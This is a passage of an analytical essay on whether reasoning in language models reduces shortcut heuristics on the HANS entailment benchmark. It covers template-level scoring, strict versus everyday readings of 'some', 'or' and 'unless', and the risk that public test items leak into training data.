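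Writing out steps doesn't seem to explain by itself why reasoning models favour logic. When Ozeki and colleagues added a chain-of-thought prompt to the three ordinary models, Qwen's bias moved towards logic (from −45 to −27), Llama's moved away from it (from −29 to −41), and OLMo's hardly changed. Training is a more likely cause, since developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and similar problems. An instruction to answer by everyday intuition only partly worked on the two GPT-OSS models, which split their answers about evenly, while an instruction to use strict formal logic brought both to at least +97. The everyday labels come from annotators with expertise in logic, so a survey of ordinary readers might change some of them.

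Kou and colleagues compare each model only with itself, at different amounts of thinking. Thinking made 30 of 40 open-weight models less likely to read "some" as "not all" or to read "or" as "not both". For Qwen3-32B, the rates of these readings fell by 51 and 47 percentage points.

They also stopped the models' reasoning at various points and made them answer. Qwen3-8B took "some" to mean "not all" in 36% of cases before any reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% at the end. In about two-thirds of its reasoning texts, the model would have given this everyday reading if stopped at some early point, but finished with the literal one.

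The effect is not universal, since thinking made DeepSeek-V4 read "some" less literally. Thinking also improved some inferences that rely on context. For example, Qwen3-8B got 17.5 points better at interpreting indirect answers, such as when someone is asked whether they want a new challenge and complains about being bored at work.

### A higher score with the same heuristic

Suppose a model never matches words but answers "entailment" whenever a hypothesis seems likely. It will get some of the "knew" and "unless" items wrong. If reasoning leads it to answer "entailment" only when the premise guarantees the hypothesis, it will get those items right, and it will lose little on the entailed items because nearly all of them count as entailment under either standard. Balanced accuracy and d′ would both rise, making it look as though reasoning had overcome a shortcut that the model never used.

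A model that does match words could improve in the same way. It might still lean towards "entailment" because of the overlap, then look for a case where the hypothesis is false and find one. The heuristic would still decide the answer whenever the model skipped this check or found no such case.

Neither study tested HANS, and the findings of Kou and colleagues don't directly apply to it. "Some" plays no part in the HANS templates. Some items do use "or", such as "The judges resigned, or the athletes mentioned the author", but that sentence doesn't entail that the athletes mentioned anyone, whether "or" allows both or only one. A habit of checking for strict entailment might still carry over to HANS.

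That habit should raise accuracy on items with "knew", "said", "probably" and "unless", change it little on items with swapped subjects and objects, and lower it on items with "before". Improvement on the swapped items would be much better evidence that reasoning makes a model use grammar.

Comparing two of the patterns tested by Ozeki and colleagues helps separate strictness from word matching. "It must be raining or snowing" begins with "It must be raining", so a model using the subsequence heuristic would infer the second sentence from the first. That inference is logically invalid, and ordinary readers reject it. The reasoning models rejected it every time. Replacing "must" with "might" leaves the overlap unchanged, and the inference is still logically invalid, but ordinary readers accept it. The reasoning models accepted it 59% of the time. A rule based on overlap alone would have accepted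 both patterns equally often, so strictness is the better explanation for the rejected "might" items. The ordinary models with chain-of-thought prompts came closer to everyday judgement overall, rejecting 90% of the "must" items and accepting 97% of the "might" items.

Entailment is a strict relation, so a model that becomes stricter arguably deserves a higher score, but that doesn't show that a heuristic has weakened. The crowd workers who labelled MNLI, however, used a looser standard (McCoy and colleagues mention a "non-strict definition" of contradiction). Demonstrations from MNLI may therefore teach a model to read more loosely than HANS allows, which could be part of the reason they make models answer "entailment" more often.

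### Five templates in each cell

Each combination of heuristic and label in HANS has only five templates with equal numbers of items. If a₁ to a₅ are a model's accuracies on them, its score is

score = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅) / 5,

and failing one template completely costs 20 points. BERT's 16% on the non-entailed constituent items is an average of very different results:

| Construction | Example (non-entailment) | BERT |
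|---|---|---|
| Clause after "unless" or "if" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. / The senators ran. | 50% |
| Main clause beside it | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. / The doctors resigned. | 0% |
| Clause after a verb such as "said" | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. / The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
| "Or" | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. / The athletes saw the author. | 1% |
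| Adverb such as "probably" | Probably the artists saw the authors. / The artists saw the authors. | 8% |

Adding more sentences of the same kinds wouldn't make the average a better estimate of performance on other constructions. If we treat the five templates as a random sample of possible templates, BERT's 16% average has a standard error of about nine points, however many items each template contains.

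GPT-4's zero-shot score on this part of the Shortcut Suite was exactly 80.0%. It might have made errors on every template, or handled four perfectly and failed the fifth. It scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 92.0% with demonstrations alone, and 88.0% with both. GPT-4's results by template don't seem to have been published, so it is unclear which explanation is right. If it failed one template, that could plausibly be the one with a main clause beside "unless", where an everyday reading supports the wrong answer. In that case, one of the clearest gains credited to reasoning might only reflect a stricter reading of one word.

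Yuan and colleagues also appear to have run GPT-4 on fewer than the Shortcut Suite's 1,500 items per cell. All 18 of its HANS scores under the three prompts other than plain zero-shot are whole multiples of 1/150, which suggests samples of 150 items per cell, or 30 per template.

Some results are too extreme for a single template to explain. LLaMA2-13B scored 0.8% zero-shot on the same items, so it failed on all five templates. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, hand-written reasoning lowered text-davinci-002's score on these items by 50 points. If the sample covered the templates about equally, performance must have dropped on at least three of them. GPT-4's 14-point drop in the same experiment could have come from one template.

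Publishing scores by template would settle much of this without further experiments. Researchers could then count how many of the 15 non-entailed templates improve with reasoning. If each template were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of 12 or more improving would be less than 2%, and the chance of all five templates in a given cell improving would be about 3%.

### Seven years in public

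HANS has been online since 2019, along with its code, templates and many worked examples, so it may be in the training data of any model trained on web text. Mueller and colleagues report that Bard, a Google chatbot they didn't otherwise test, generated a statement that it had seen datasets like HANS. When the GPT models were asked about the study's sentence-rewriting data, they generated no such statement about it.

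Neither response is strong evidence. A chatbot has no list of its training documents, and it answers questions about its training the same way it answers any other question. Bard could have learned about HANS from papers that discuss it without seeing any test items, or simply agreed with the question. A model could also have trained on the items and be unable to report it. Searching the training text gives far better evidence, but outsiders can rarely do that. The search by Madaan and colleagues found almost nothing from HANS, but it covered only two models of their own.

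Developers can also fine-tune a model on similar pairs, and you can't tell from a high score whether they did. *C2PO* (2025) describes a DeepSeek-based model tuned to resist bias shortcuts that scores 99.6% on HANS, the harder test, but only 65.9% on the ordinary pairs in MNLI. In the same comparison, GPT-4 scores 65.1% on HANS and 80.1% on MNLI. The tuned model's pattern of scores could come from training on HANS-like sentences, or from a general method that happens to suit HANS.

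Exposure to the test items is a poor explanation for low scores. A model that had memorised the answer key shouldn't get 65% with one prompt and about 90% with another, as GPT-4 did in *C2PO* and the Shortcut Suite. Exposure should also matter less when researchers compare the same model on the same items with and without thinking. Kou and colleagues make this argument about their own test sentences, though they still wrote new ones for part of the study. This holds only if memorisation helps equally in both conditions. If a model already recalls the answer without thinking, thinking can't raise its score, and the comparison would hide a real benefit.

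Rebuilt items would provide a direct test, but they need constructions that HANS doesn't contain, as well as new nouns and verbs. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT with added pairs, it reached nearly 100% even though none of those pairs were HANS items, so knowing the templates was enough.

A test also needs both labels for every construction, as another of their experiments shows. They withheld six of the 30 templates from the added training pairs and tested BERT on those six. It scored 100% on "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", where the senators needn't have run, but 3% on "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", where the banker did run. As with passive sentences, BERT had apparently learned to give the construction one label. If the test had included only the "unless" sentences, BERT would have seemed to understand them.

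Training on HANS-like pairs taught BERT something more general. Its accuracy rose sharply on short comparative sentences from another dataset, which use different words and a construction absent from HANS, and rose modestly on longer ones. So a model that has seen HANS may have learned some grammar from it as well as the answers.

Researchers could also alter the published items so that the answer changes, for instance by replacing "unless" with "because". A model that has memorized the original would tend to give the old label. Testing models on the original, altered and new items, with and without reasoning, would show whether reasoning also helps beyond the sentences they may already know.
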